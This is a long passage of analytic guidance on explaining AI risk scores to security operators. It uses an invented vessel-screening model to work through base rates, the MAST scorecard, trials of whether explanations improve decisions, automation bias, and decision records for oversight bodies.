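Writers can easily forget the last item, the information the system did not have. The model in the invented example has no access to cargo manifests. An officer who doesn't know this may not read the manifest, assuming the model has already used it.

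### What a screen showing "0.73" leaves out

In the invented example, nobody has yet compared the model's scores with what inspectors found. Suppose the agency now does so by inspecting all 10,000 ships that use a route in one season. Twenty carry contraband. The model flagged 15 of those 20, along with 200 ships that carried none.

share of flags that are right = 15 / (15 + 200) = 0.07

The model flags three-quarters of the smugglers and only 2 per cent of the innocent ships. Yet 93 of every 100 flags are wrong, because innocent ships outnumber smugglers by 499 to 1. An officer who sees only "0.73" will probably read it as a 73 per cent chance of contraband, which is ten times too high. The highest possible score is 0.73, given to a ship with all four of the features the model uses. An officer who doesn't know this may think 0.73 is a middling score and save her effort for a 0.9 that will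 never appear.

Overall accuracy is no better as a guide. The model classifies 9,795 of the 10,000 ships correctly, or 98 per cent, but a model that never flagged anything would classify 99.8 per cent correctly. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2023) describes a neural network that searched satellite images of southeastern China for missile sites. It matched human analysts' accuracy of 90 per cent and worked eighty times faster. An analyst looking at one of its detections would still need to know how many of them are false, which she can't work out from the accuracy figure alone.

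A flag that is right 7 per cent of the time is still useful. Inspectors who follow the flags find contraband on about one ship in 14, compared with one in 500 if they picked ships at random. Whether a flag justifies acting depends on the action. A radio call is a small burden, a boarding is a larger one, and a seizure on this evidence would usually be wrong. In *Why AI Systems Need to Explain Themselves*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, the psychologist Chris Baber reports a calculation based on modelling human decisions. According to it, a person with no other source of information should accept an AI system's recommendation only when the system's confidence exceeds 94 per cent. The threshold must vary with how much harm a mistake would do, but a 7 per cent success rate is a reason to look further.

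The 7 per cent figure also comes from a single route. If 200 of the 10,000 ships carried contraband and the model made errors at the same rates, it would flag 150 smugglers and 196 innocent ships, so 43 per cent of its flags would be correct. The rationale should therefore name the place and period of the trial. It should also give a range, because 15 correct flags out of 215 are compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 11 per cent.

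Few agencies could inspect 10,000 ships. An agency that inspects only flagged ships can learn how many flags are right but not how many smugglers the model missed, so its rationales should not imply that it knows how many were missed.

### Nine standards and a scorecard

American intelligence analysts already have to meet nine standards for this kind of writing, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) adapts these standards for AI. It takes the form that the Department of Homeland Security uses to grade human analysis and rewords the criteria to fit a system and its outputs. The resulting scorecard, MAST, has one item for each standard. An assessor scores each item 0 (poor), 1 (fair), 2 (good) or 3 (excellent), where 3 means that the system meets the standard and 0 that it provides nothing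 towards it.

The middle column below follows their summary of the directive's 2015 text, and the right-hand column applies it to the invented vessel.

| Standard | What the analyst must do | Question about the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sourcing | Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods | How old is the port history, and who compiled it? |
| 2. Uncertainty | Express and explain the uncertainty in major judgments | How often are flags like this one right? |
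| 3. Distinguishing | Separate the underlying information from assumptions and judgments | Which lines are records, and which are a model's inference? |
| 4. Analysis of alternatives | Present other explanations and their likelihood or implications | Could jamming explain the transponder gap? |
| 5. Customer relevance | Address the reader's needs and the implications | Does this help her decide whether to board? |
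| 6. Logical argumentation | Reason clearly and without flaws | Do the inputs support an inspection? |
| 7. Consistency | Explain any change from earlier judgments | Why did the model clear the same ship last month? |
| 8. Accuracy | Judge accurately, and be precise about likelihood, timing and nature | Is there an absolute probability? |
| 9. Visualization | Use visual material where it clarifies | Would a map of the gap help? |

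Standard 8 calls for absolute probabilities as well as relative ones, which makes the base rate directly relevant. Saying that a flagged vessel is "thirty-five times as likely to carry contraband as the average ship" is accurate but sounds damning. An analyst following the standard would write that the ship has about a 7 in 100 chance of carrying contraband.

Blasch and colleagues scored three prototypes to show how the table works. One of them, ACT, links chat messages to moving objects in surveillance video. It got 3 for sourcing and for accuracy but 0 for alternatives, because it offered none. They accepted the 0, reasoning that ACT reports in real time and its users have little time to consider options. WATCHMAN, a tool for studying years of documents about a region, got 3 for alternatives because it lists its top 20 assessments. The scores are notional, drawn from earlier reports of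 user tests, and do not show that either tool improves decisions.

ACT's scores total 17 out of 27 and WATCHMAN's 25, but the totals are less informative than the individual items because a system could reach 17 with a 0 for uncertainty, which few operators could accept. Blasch and colleagues leave users to decide what level is acceptable. Cohen, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *PADTHAI-MM*, make that decision part of the design process by having the team set a target for every item before building anything. They also note that MAST-based designs have made systems seem more trustworthy without guaranteeing better outcomes.

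MAST has no item for faithfulness. A language model's memo could contain a tidy argument unrelated to how the model reached its recommendation, and an assessor who had only the memo might well give it a 3 for logical argumentation.

### What British officials asked for

From June 2023 to January 2024, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) studied how analysts should tell ministers and senior officials about "AI-enriched intelligence", meaning findings that come wholly or partly from machine learning. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned the work. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews and focus groups with 30 intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials, followed by a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior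 officials had to respond to an election security scenario using fictitious outputs from a plausible classifier.

The senior officials questioned the AI-enriched findings much harder than they normally would other sources. All of them were uncomfortable with outputs from a model that nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroborating evidence that people could interpret. They generally trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to determine why. They would have used the classifier's output to start an investigation, but they would not have taken high-stakes action on it alone.

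They disagreed about how much technical detail they wanted. A minority wanted to know how the model had been trained and evaluated and how it had performed in the past. Those with technical knowledge led the discussion, which shut others out of parts of it. One official knew too little about AI to feel able to decide at all. Another would have needed to discuss the model with an expert before making a policy decision. One interviewee took nearly the opposite view of what to expect of readers, and thought that a report had gone wrong if it required any skill or interpretation from them.

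Hughes and colleagues propose a layered explanation. Anyone should be able to understand the assessment itself, with technical annexes available on request and short expert briefings before major decisions. This suits readers with mixed expertise, but it assumes that people who need the annex will know to ask for it.

Hughes and colleagues' proposal for expressing uncertainty is less convincing. An analyst would reduce a model's technical measurements to accuracy and historic consistency, then combine them into a single "statistical confidence" rating. That rating would inform the choice of words from the Probability Yardstick, the standard British vocabulary for likelihood. On the invented trial, the vessel model is 98 per cent accurate and could earn an excellent rating even though 93 per cent of its flags were wrong. They do expect analysts to see finer measurements, including precision,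 the share of flags that are right. For a rare event, the analyst should give the operator the precision figure instead of folding it into a rating.

The study is also a limited guide to what the screening officer needs. It covers strategic decisions and leaves operational and tactical ones to future research. The officials in the exercise knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more cautious than usual.

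### Reasons that an operator can question

CREST's *Human Engagement Through AI* describes a 12-month project to review how AI helps human decision-makers, model the "common ground" between them and the AI, and write use cases and short guides. According to CREST's *Understanding the Problem of Explanation When Using AI in Intelligence Analysis*, an explanation is an agreement between two parties about which features of a situation matter and why. A feature can be relevant at three levels. A "cluster" is a group of features that tend to occur together, a "belief" is a reason why they do, and a "policy" justifies the belief and connects it to an action.

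For the invented vessel, the cluster is the intercept match, the gap and the port history. A belief might be that smugglers switch off their transponders before they meet another ship, and the policy is to inspect ships that show this pattern. The model supplies only the cluster, so someone at the agency has to write the belief. That person should sign it as a human judgment, because otherwise the officer may mistake a correlation in the data for a cause the model discovered.

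Baber, McCormick and Apperly (2022), in *A Human-Centered Process Model for Explainable AI*, add that the person receiving an explanation must be able to challenge it. They criticize displays, such as one for financial trading alerts, that list the features behind an alert but don't let the trader question the beliefs that led to it. A user can dispute which features the system picked out, or ask what would happen if one of them were absent. The vessel model's display could easily support the second kind of challenge by letting the officer untick "transponder gap" and see the score fall to 0.27.

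An earlier traffic-control experiment they describe shows why she needs prompting to do this. Participants had to choose how to manage a motorway ramp, compare their choice with a computer's suggestion and submit a final answer. The computer was sometimes wrong, and participants often failed to notice that it was referring to a different ramp or had misread a graph. Baber and colleagues expect trouble especially when a computer is right more than about 80 per cent of the time but not always, because users then have to scrutinize it more closely than if it were unreliable or perfect. In the vessel example, this is a reason to make the officer confirm the ship's identity before she reads any explanation.

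CREST's idea of explanation as a conversation fits poorly with some British officials' wish for a report they can take at face value. This is partly because an analyst with an afternoon can have the conversation herself, while a minister with ten minutes has to rely on someone else having had it. Knowing how analysts reach decisions would help to settle what the conversation should cover, but Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues interviewed only six analysts about this for *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*.

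### Labelling analysis that AI helped to write

Participants in Hughes and colleagues' study generally agreed that a finished report rarely needs more than a statement that AI was used. Even that may be unnecessary for some uses, such as helping to corroborate a source, where mentioning AI could burden the reader for no benefit. One interviewee feared that details about a tool would lead decision-makers to give its findings more weight and neglect other sources. But if an assessment depends on a finding supplied by AI, an error in that finding could invalidate the whole assessment.

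That suggests a test for labels. The analyst labels an AI contribution only if removing it would change the main judgment. A translation that three people have since checked would need no label, but the AI's decision that an intercepted conversation refers to the hypothetical vessel would need one, because without that decision the model clears the ship.

A label should also describe what the AI did. "AI-assisted" could cover anything from spell-checking to writing the whole report. One line can give the reader a fair idea of where mistakes might be: "A language model drafted this from 14 reports; an analyst checked each citation and wrote the main judgment."

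In the United States, the 2024 framework required a warning on intelligence analysis based solely on AI, but that rule lapsed with the framework in June 2026. ICD 203's standards on sourcing and on distinguishing information from judgment still give analysts a reason to disclose AI's role. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* calls for tradecraft standards across the intelligence community for using AI tools, including tools that test competing hypotheses at scale. If those tools work, poor scores for considering alternatives will be harder to excuse.

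The British government's *Human centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* covers how analysts and AI should work together. Hughes and colleagues recommended more specific rules, asking the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for British analysts, to define standard terms for AI's limitations and a threshold for telling decision-makers that AI was involved.

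### Marking a reason that nobody has tested

A rationale usually contains several reasons, and the agency may have tested some of them and not others. The writer should therefore mark each reason separately. Three marks are enough:

- "Calculated" means that the reason's effect on the output follows from weights that people can read.
- "Tested" means that somebody removed the input in this case and recorded how the output changed.
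- "Untested" means that nobody has checked whether the reason affected the output.

None of these marks indicates whether the reason is true. Suppose a language model matched the intercept to the invented vessel and wrote that the speakers had named the ship. A linguist can listen and confirm that they did, but this doesn't show that the name led to the match, which the model may have based on the owner's surname. With the transponder gap, the effect on the score has been calculated, but the gap itself may have come from bad reception. The writer should record separately who checked the fact and whether anyone checked its effect, because the officer needs to know both.

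The wording of a reason matters as much as the mark showing whether it has been tested. The writer should use "The model's text cites the ship's name (untested)" rather than "The model matched the call because the speakers named the ship," which claims a cause. The mark belongs beside the reason, since an officer in a hurry will not read a general disclaimer at the foot of the screen. The writer should also avoid describing an explanation's faithfulness with terms such as "likely," because an analyst will read them as statements about the ship.

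An officer can still use an untested reason as a lead. If she confirms the underlying fact, it becomes part of her own grounds for acting, and she should record it as hers. When the agency installs a new version of the model, reasons marked "tested" go back to "untested" until someone tests them again.

### Two rationales for the invented vessel

Chris Taylor's *Reading the Room*, a report on Australian intelligence, argues that agencies lose influence when their intelligence reaches readers in the wrong form or at the wrong speed (described in The Strategist's *Australia’s intelligence community can’t meet the AI age with an analogue product*, 2026). The explanation for the invented vessel needs at least two forms. The first is for an officer on a patrol boat who has to decide within seconds whether to turn towards the vessel.

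> This is an invented example. Inspection is recommended for Vessel 4417, but this is not a finding of smuggling. About 7 in 100 flags are right. The flag depends on all three pieces of evidence: an untested intercept match, a transponder gap from today, and port history that is 14 months old. If there is jamming nearby, the gap should be disregarded and the flag no longer holds. The assessment did not include the cargo papers.

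It contains all six items, although it names jamming as the only failure condition and gives little more than dates for the sources. It leaves out the change of owner because the flag doesn't depend on it. An analyst with an hour gets the following version.

| Part | Text (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Output | Vessel 4417: inspection recommended. Score 0.73, threshold 0.50. The score ranks ships, and 0.73 is the highest possible. |
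| Track record | In last season's trial on this route, 15 of 215 flags were right: 7 in 100, with a range of 4 to 11. The model missed 5 of 20 smugglers. |
| Intercept match | Call of 2 April. A language model judged that it concerns this ship and cited the ship's name (untested). No linguist has listened. Score without the match: 0.18 (calculated). |
| Transponder gap | Coast receivers, 3 May, 02:10 to 08:10. Score without it: 0.27 (calculated). |
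| Port history | Port-call database, 14 months old. Score without it: 0.38 (calculated). |
| Change of owner | Ship register, 11 March. Score without it: 0.62, still flagged (calculated). |
| Other explanations | Jamming or bad reception; another ship with a similar name; an outdated port record. |
| Change since last time | The model cleared this ship on 12 April at 0.27. The gap is the only new input. |
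| Fails when | Jamming is widespread, or traffic differs from last season's. |
| Not seen | Cargo manifest, crew list, other countries' inspections. |
| Check first | Ask the coast station about jamming. Then have a linguist listen to the call. |

The row on failure includes changes in traffic because machine learning models can degrade as the data they process drifts away from their training data. Hughes and colleagues cite research that found this degradation in 91 per cent of cases.

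Here is how the two versions and the bare number might score on MAST. The scores are illustrative, and another assessor could reasonably set several of them a point higher or lower.

| Standard | "0.73" alone | Seconds | One hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sourcing | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2. Uncertainty | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 3. Distinguishing | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 4. Analysis of alternatives | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5. Customer relevance | 1 | 3 | 3 |
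| 6. Logical argumentation | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 7. Consistency | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 8. Accuracy | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 9. Visualization | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total out of 27 | 1 | 13 | 23 |

The bare number gets its one point because it at least ranks the ships. The short version's two zeros are acceptable because an officer on a patrol boat can do without a map or the ship's record in April. A zero for alternatives would be harder to accept here than it was for ACT, because jamming is the innocent explanation most likely to prevent a needless boarding. The longer version loses a point on alternatives because it lists three without estimating how likely each one is.

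Because MAST does not cover faithfulness, the agency should check each reason's mark against the test records before anyone scores the text.

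## Testing whether explanations improve operators' decisions

The screening officer may make the same mistakes with an explanation as without it, even if the explanation is faithful, clearly written and scores 23 points on MAST. To find out whether it helps, the agency has to give it to some officers and not to others, using cases whose right answers the agency already knows.

A trial of explanations can measure trust, agreement or joint accuracy, which people often confuse. Trust is how much operators say they would rely on the system. Agreement is how often their final decisions match its recommendations. Joint accuracy is how often the operator and the system together reach the right decision.

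*Appropriate reliance* means accepting the system's correct outputs and rejecting its wrong ones, so measuring it requires two rates. Suppose the agency runs a trial in which the vessel model recommends either inspecting or clearing a ship. Two groups of officers each make 1,000 decisions, and the model is right in 800 of each group's cases.

| Invented trial | Recommendation only | Recommendation and explanation |
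|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 640 of 800 (80%) | 720 of 800 (90%) |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 120 of 200 (60%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Agreement with the model | 72% | 88% |
| Joint accuracy | 76% | 76% |

With only two options, an officer who rejects a wrong recommendation makes the right decision, so

joint accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

where p is the share of recommendations that are right, a is the rate at which officers accept those, and r is the rate at which they reject the wrong ones. The explanation raised agreement by 16 points and left accuracy where it was. Both groups did worse than the model alone, which was right 80 per cent of the time.

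The tie also depends on p. If the model were right 95 per cent of the time, officers with the explanation would be right 86.5 per cent of the time and those without it 79 per cent. If jamming cut the model's accuracy to 50 per cent, the figures would be 55 per cent with the explanation and 70 per cent without it. An agency that reported only joint accuracy would not learn that this explanation harms decisions most when the model is often wrong.

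The trial should count a recommendation as wrong only if the officer had some means of noticing the error, such as a jamming notice in the file. Some innocent ships have all four of the model's features and nothing in their files to show that they are innocent, and an officer who inspects one has done nothing unreasonable.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

The officers who saw the explanation accepted 160 of the 200 wrong recommendations despite evidence against them. This is automation bias, and it can lead to errors of commission, such as boarding a ship on bad advice, and errors of omission, such as ignoring a suspicious ship because the system raised no alert. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gives the example of two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot missile system killed three people. The system's automated tracking and identification failed,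 and the operators' organization routinely defaulted to the automated settings.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine is reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

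In a 2023 experiment, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents identified an aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Those with the least background in AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The experiment compared people who already differed in background and did not train anyone, so it does not show whether a one-hour briefing on AI would make officers rely on it too much.

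In May 2025, Horowitz and Kahn, working with Samotin, repeated their experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier public sample. The cadets were less prone to both kinds of error and better at judging when to trust the algorithm. This gives some reason to doubt Horowitz and Kahn's earlier argument that the public was a fair stand-in for the relatively junior personnel who identify aircraft.

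The survey of West Point cadets is weak evidence about serving officers. The cadets were students, the survey took a median of 12 minutes, and 55 per cent of those invited did not complete it. The difference could also come from who applies to West Point, and Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove that training caused it.

Neither experiment compared advice with reasons to advice without them. The 2023 survey came closest by describing the adviser as either highly competent or less competent, which affected how people responded. This is some reason to expect officers to notice the model's track record when a rationale includes it.

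### The MAST experiments

*Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba et al., 2024) reports the most direct test of explanations on security staff. The researchers recruited 152 airport screening officers and 25 intelligence analysts at the Department of Homeland Security, and the results cover 146 of the officers and 23 of the analysts. They built two systems, each with one version designed to score high on MAST, the scorecard based on American analytic standards, and another designed to score low. They randomly assigned each participant to one version.

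The officers used Facewise, which compares the photograph on an identity document with one supposedly taken at the airport. They judged each pair themselves before seeing the algorithm's decision. The low version then showed little more than "same" or "different" and the document's expiry date. The high version added a confidence figure, warnings about expired or altered documents, and a page that described the training data and highlighted the facial features that influenced the decision. The researchers chose many of the 80 pairs because they were hard. The algorithm had been right 95 per cent of the time in earlier tests, but was right only about 56 per cent of the time on the difficult images.

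The analysts used READIT, which groups and summarizes documents. They had about an hour to find a terrorist plot in news reports from a fictional city and describe it in 250 words. Some of the reports were planted to mislead them. In the high version, analysts could open the original articles, reorder the topics by how closely they were related, and read about the model's data and possible biases. The low version gave them summaries.

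| Average result | Facewise, high | Facewise, low | READIT, high | READIT, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 73 | 11 | 12 |
| MAST rating, from 9 to 36 | 26.5 | 21.0 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Trust, first questionnaire | 4.62 | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
| Trust, second questionnaire | 4.26 | 4.00 | 4.57 | 3.73 |
| Performance | 77% correct | 75% correct | 2.82 out of 5 | 3.33 out of 5 |

Participants gave the high versions clearly better MAST ratings. They also trusted those versions more, but only one of the four differences in trust shown here, on the first Facewise questionnaire, was statistically significant. Within each experiment, people who gave a system a higher MAST rating also tended to trust it more.

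Neither difference in performance was statistically significant. Given the spread in officers' scores, the true effect behind the Facewise gap of 2 percentage points could be anything from a loss of about half a point to a gain of about 4.5. With 73 officers in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a gap only if it was at least 3.5 points. Detecting a 2-point gain would have required about 220 officers in each group. Officers also took longer with the high version, at 13.3 seconds per decision compared with 11.3, which adds nearly seven minutes over a queue of 200 travellers.

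The READIT result is even less certain. Analysts with the high version wrote slightly worse reports on average, but with 23 people the true difference could be as much as two points in favour of the low version or one point in favour of the high. One of the added features may also have confused them. In pilot tests, people thought the size of a bubble on a chart showed how important a topic was, when it showed how often the topic came up. The team explained the chart in a video but did not check whether the analysts had understood it.

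Salehi and colleagues warn that higher MAST ratings may not bring better joint performance, and they leave open whether MAST is related to appropriate trust. Their results justify the warning. They used MAST both to design the systems and to rate them, so the higher ratings mainly show that users noticed the features the designers had added. They argue that this is fair because the raters had no part in the design. That addresses the concern about bias, but the ratings still don't measure whether users made good decisions. The high-MAST versions also differed from the low-MAST ones in many ways, so the small gain on Facewise, if it is real, might have come from the document warnings rather than any explanation of the face match.

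Cohen and colleagues summarize their follow-up analysis of the face-matching task as showing that aspects of how people interacted with the system help explain when and how the MAST features improved decisions. An agency that runs its own trial should therefore record what officers do, such as whether they open the details page, as well as what they decide.

### When an explanation helps

Research outside the security agencies has had similar results. Cohen and colleagues cite three studies to support the view that explanations can make a system seem more trustworthy without substantially improving decisions. They describe the wider evidence on explainable AI as mixed.

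Extra information can change how people decide without changing how often they are right. In the face-matching experiment in *Automated face recognition assists with low prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024), participants were equally accurate whether they saw the system's similarity score or only its decision. But when they saw only the decision, they leaned towards calling a pair a match and were overconfident about difficult pairs.

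An explanation is more likely to be useful, rather than just persuasive, if the officer can use it to check something. If she reads "The flag depends on a transponder gap from 02:10 to 08:10", she can check with the coast station and may learn that there was jamming. A confidence figure or a highlighted nose is only more output from the same algorithm, and gives her no independent way to test it. If it only reassures her, as Wood warned, she may accept wrong advice as readily as right advice.

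The check also has to be quick. Suppose a fifth of the recommendations are wrong and a check catches half of the errors, so the officer finds one error in every ten checks. If each check takes two minutes, she spends 20 minutes to find an error. If each takes half an hour, she spends five hours, and with a queue of ships waiting she will probably stop checking. An explanation that shortens the check from half an hour to two minutes could raise the rejection rate even if it didn't lower her trust in the model.

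Whether an explanation can help also depends on how accurate the operators are compared with the system. The system in the 2024 face-matching experiment got every pair right and no participant did, so overruling it could only have made them less accurate. No explanation could have helped them more than an instruction to always agree with it. Facewise was wrong on nearly half of the difficult images, so the officers had far more errors to correct. The people most likely to improve a decision are those with information the model lacks, such as an officer who has read the cargo manifest. An agency needs to measure how accurate the officers and the model each are alone before it can tell whether an explanation could help.

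Officers' past experience with a system affects how they use its advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. But people tend to distrust a system as soon as they catch it in a mistake, according to research that Cohen and colleagues cite. An explanation that works in an officer's first week may therefore not work after six months without a visible error, or just after the officer has seen one.

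### A trial to run before fielding

The agency should randomly assign officers to three groups. The first works from the files alone, the second also gets the model's recommendation, and the third gets the files, the recommendation and the explanation. Comparing the second and third groups isolates the effect of the explanation. Without the second group, the agency could credit the explanation with a benefit that came from the recommendation.

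A fourth group is worth adding if there are enough officers. This group gets explanations that match the faithful ones in length and style but cite inputs with little effect on the output, like the change of owner in the invented model. If these officers accept as many recommendations as those with the faithful explanation, they are probably persuaded more by the wording than by the reasons. The agency should tell them afterwards that the inputs cited had little effect.

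*Seeding* means placing known errors among the cases. The best source is the system's own past mistakes, because errors that trial staff invent are likely to be too easy to spot. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) show how much the source matters in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*. In research sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security, they collected false matches, which are pairs of different people that one of four commercial face-recognition algorithms would treat as the same person. They mixed these with genuine matches, and 801 untrained volunteers each judged 12 pairs without seeing the algorithm's decision.

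The volunteers judged 8.5 per cent of the false matches to show the same person when the pairs came from the loosest security setting, and 21 per cent when they came from the strictest. A strict setting removes the easy errors, so the remaining false matches are close lookalikes. The volunteers recognized only 67 per cent of the genuine matches, so they would have overruled the algorithm on a third of its correct matches.

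Fewer false matches still get past review at the strictest setting, so this is no reason to loosen it. In a million comparisons of different people, the loosest setting produces 1,000 false matches, of which reviewers with these error rates would miss about 90. The strictest produces 10, of which they would miss about two. But because reviewers miss a larger share at the strict setting, a trial that seeded errors from the loose one would overestimate how well officers review the strict setting's matches.

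At the strictest setting, volunteers missed false matches almost twice as often with one algorithm as with another of similar accuracy. Edakoth and colleagues conclude that, before choosing an algorithm, agencies should consider how well people can catch its errors. That principle is sound, but the ranking of these four algorithms is less reliable because each one's figure rests on three pairs of faces, and one unusually close pair could shift it. An agency should draw its seeded errors from many cases.

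For the vessels, the seeded files should include gaps caused by jamming, intercepts that refer to another ship with a similar name, and outdated port records, each with evidence that would let an attentive officer catch the error. Ships that the model wrongly cleared should be included only if officers see cleared ships in practice. Staff should shuffle the files and withhold the answers until the end, since an officer who learns of an error early may distrust every later file.

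The number of seeded errors is a compromise. If nearly every recommendation in daily work is sound, a trial in which half are wrong will make officers unusually alert, but one with a realistic number of errors may contain too few to measure anything. In the 2024 face-matching experiment, 10 per cent of the pairs were mismatches. For the vessels, 20 per cent would keep the trial to a manageable size, and the agency can then use the formula for joint accuracy to adjust the two rates for the share of errors it expects in service.

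Tests should use the time limits operators face on the job. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that, in the war with Iran, the US military's Maven Smart System gave senior commanders information for decisions in minutes, when it had previously taken hours or days. An agency that gives analysts an afternoon to study an explanation learns little about how a commander would use it in minutes. The short and long rationales for the invented vessel need separate trials, with seconds per case for the short one and up to an hour for the long one.

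The number of cases depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. Suppose officers with only the recommendation reject 60 per cent of wrong outputs, and the agency wants to know whether the explanation raises this to 70. The number of decisions on wrong outputs needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₂ − r₁)²

where r₁ is 0.6 and r₂ is 0.7. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement of that size. The answer is 353.

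That figure assumes 353 unrelated decisions, but one officer's decisions resemble each other because some people check everything and others check nothing. The corrected figure is 353 multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wrong outputs each officer sees and ρ is the correlation between an officer's decisions on them. If each officer gets 40 cases, of which 8 are wrong, and ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.7 and each group needs about 600 decisions on wrong outputs, or 75 officers. With that many officers, the test would also measure the change in acceptance of right outputs to within about 5 percentage points. The value of ρ is a guess, but a small pilot could provide an estimate.

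Three groups of 75 would require 225 officers, and Salehi and colleagues could find only 25 analysts. A small unit can instead have each officer do some cases with the explanation and others without it, in random order. This needs fewer people because it compares each officer with herself. But an officer who has learned from the explanations to ask about jamming may keep asking about it in cases without them, which would make the explanations look less useful than they are.

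Before the trial starts, the agency should write down what result would justify fielding the explanation. It might require that officers reject more wrong outputs, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance, that their acceptance of right outputs fall by no more than 5 percentage points, and that they finish within the time limit. It can also ask them about trust, but it should not field an explanation that fails these tests just because officers rate it highly. The explanation in the invented trial fails badly, since rejection of wrong outputs fell from 60 per cent to 20 per cent. The agency might move "ask the coast station about jamming" to the top of the screen, remove the model's score, and repeat the trial with new officers and new files.

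## Keeping records that an oversight body can examine

A trial measures how explanations affect officers on average. But an inspector general who reviews a single boarding a year after it happened wants to know whether the decision was lawful, necessary and proportionate, and what part the AI played in it.

A boarding is lawful if the agency had the power to carry it out and to use each input for that purpose. It is necessary if no milder step, such as a radio call, would have worked, and proportionate if the expected benefit justified the burden on the crew. The officer's rationale for the hypothetical vessel helps answer these questions but doesn't settle any of them. For example, it includes the date of the intercepted call but not the warrant that allowed the agency to record it.

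Proportionality also depends on what happened to other ships. In last season's invented trial, boarding every flagged ship would mean stopping 200 innocent crews to catch 15 smugglers. A reviewer can weigh that only if the agency keeps records of all its flags, including those that did not lead to a smuggler.

To judge the AI's part in a decision, the reviewer needs to know what the officer would have done without it. The best evidence is a note the officer wrote of their own view before seeing the score. If the officer had already written "inspect", the flag didn't change the outcome, but if the officer had written "clear", it did. An officer on a patrol boat may not have time to write a note, and the reviewer then has to infer the answer from what the officer did after the flag appeared.

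van Gerwen, Constantino and colleagues (2024), in *To Know What You Do Not Know*, describe another difficulty. Two analysts pass their findings to a third, who has no formal way to assess how uncertain the original sources were. Oversight bodies may later use some of the same intelligence to judge whether an intervention was proportionate. A reviewer who gets only the third analyst's summary knows even less than that analyst did, so the record has to reach back to the sources.

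### What the record contains

A *decision record* contains the inputs, outputs, model version, tool use and human actions behind one decision. The example below also includes the legal authority and the result of the inspection.

| Field | Entry for the invented vessel | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Authority and purpose | Power to inspect cargo; warrant allowing use of the intercept against smuggling | Was the decision lawful? |
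| Inputs | All four, each with its source, its date and a copy as it stood on 3 May | What did the agency know, and how old was it? |
| Model and prompt version | Version and weights of the scoring model; version, full prompt and settings of the language model that matched the intercept | Which system produced this, and had anyone tested it? |
| Output | Score 0.73, threshold 0.50, "inspect" | What did the AI recommend? |
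| Tool calls | Two searches of the intercept database, with the results | Where did the AI look, and where did it not look? |
| Explanation shown | The short rationale, exactly as it appeared on the officer's screen | What did the officer have reason to believe? |
| Human action | Call to the coast station at 11:09; order to board at 11:16; the officer's own reasons | Did a person exercise judgment? |
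| Time spent | 12 minutes from opening the file to the order | Was there time to check anything? |
| Outcome | No contraband found | Was the flag right? |

The agency should save the explanation when the system shows it to the officer. If the agency regenerates the text later, the reviewer may read a better explanation than the officer did.

A log of tool calls can give a reviewer grounds to doubt a reason that has not been tested. For example, the language model cited the ship's name as its reason for the intercept match. If the log shows a search for the owner's surname but none for the ship's name, the reviewer has cause to run a deletion test.

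The time field is useful mainly at the extremes. An officer who ordered the boarding four seconds after opening the file cannot have read a page about jamming. A reviewer can conclude little from twelve minutes, because the officer may have spent ten of them on the radio about another ship, and officers who know that reviewers check the figure may leave files open. But without the time field, a reviewer has only a box marked "approved". Van Gerwen and colleagues list a bias called "false sense of validation", in which people act on less complete information because they believe that a human is in the loop.

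An opinion article in The Cipher Brief distinguishes the provenance of input data, which is its origin, from its lineage, which is what happened to it afterwards. Suppose a clerk mistakenly merged the port records of two ships with similar names. The provenance entry, "port-call database", would still be correct, and only the lineage would reveal the mistake. The article also calls for defining what a human reviewer is expected to verify. Without that definition, an inspector general can't tell whether the reviewer neglected a check or was never assigned it.

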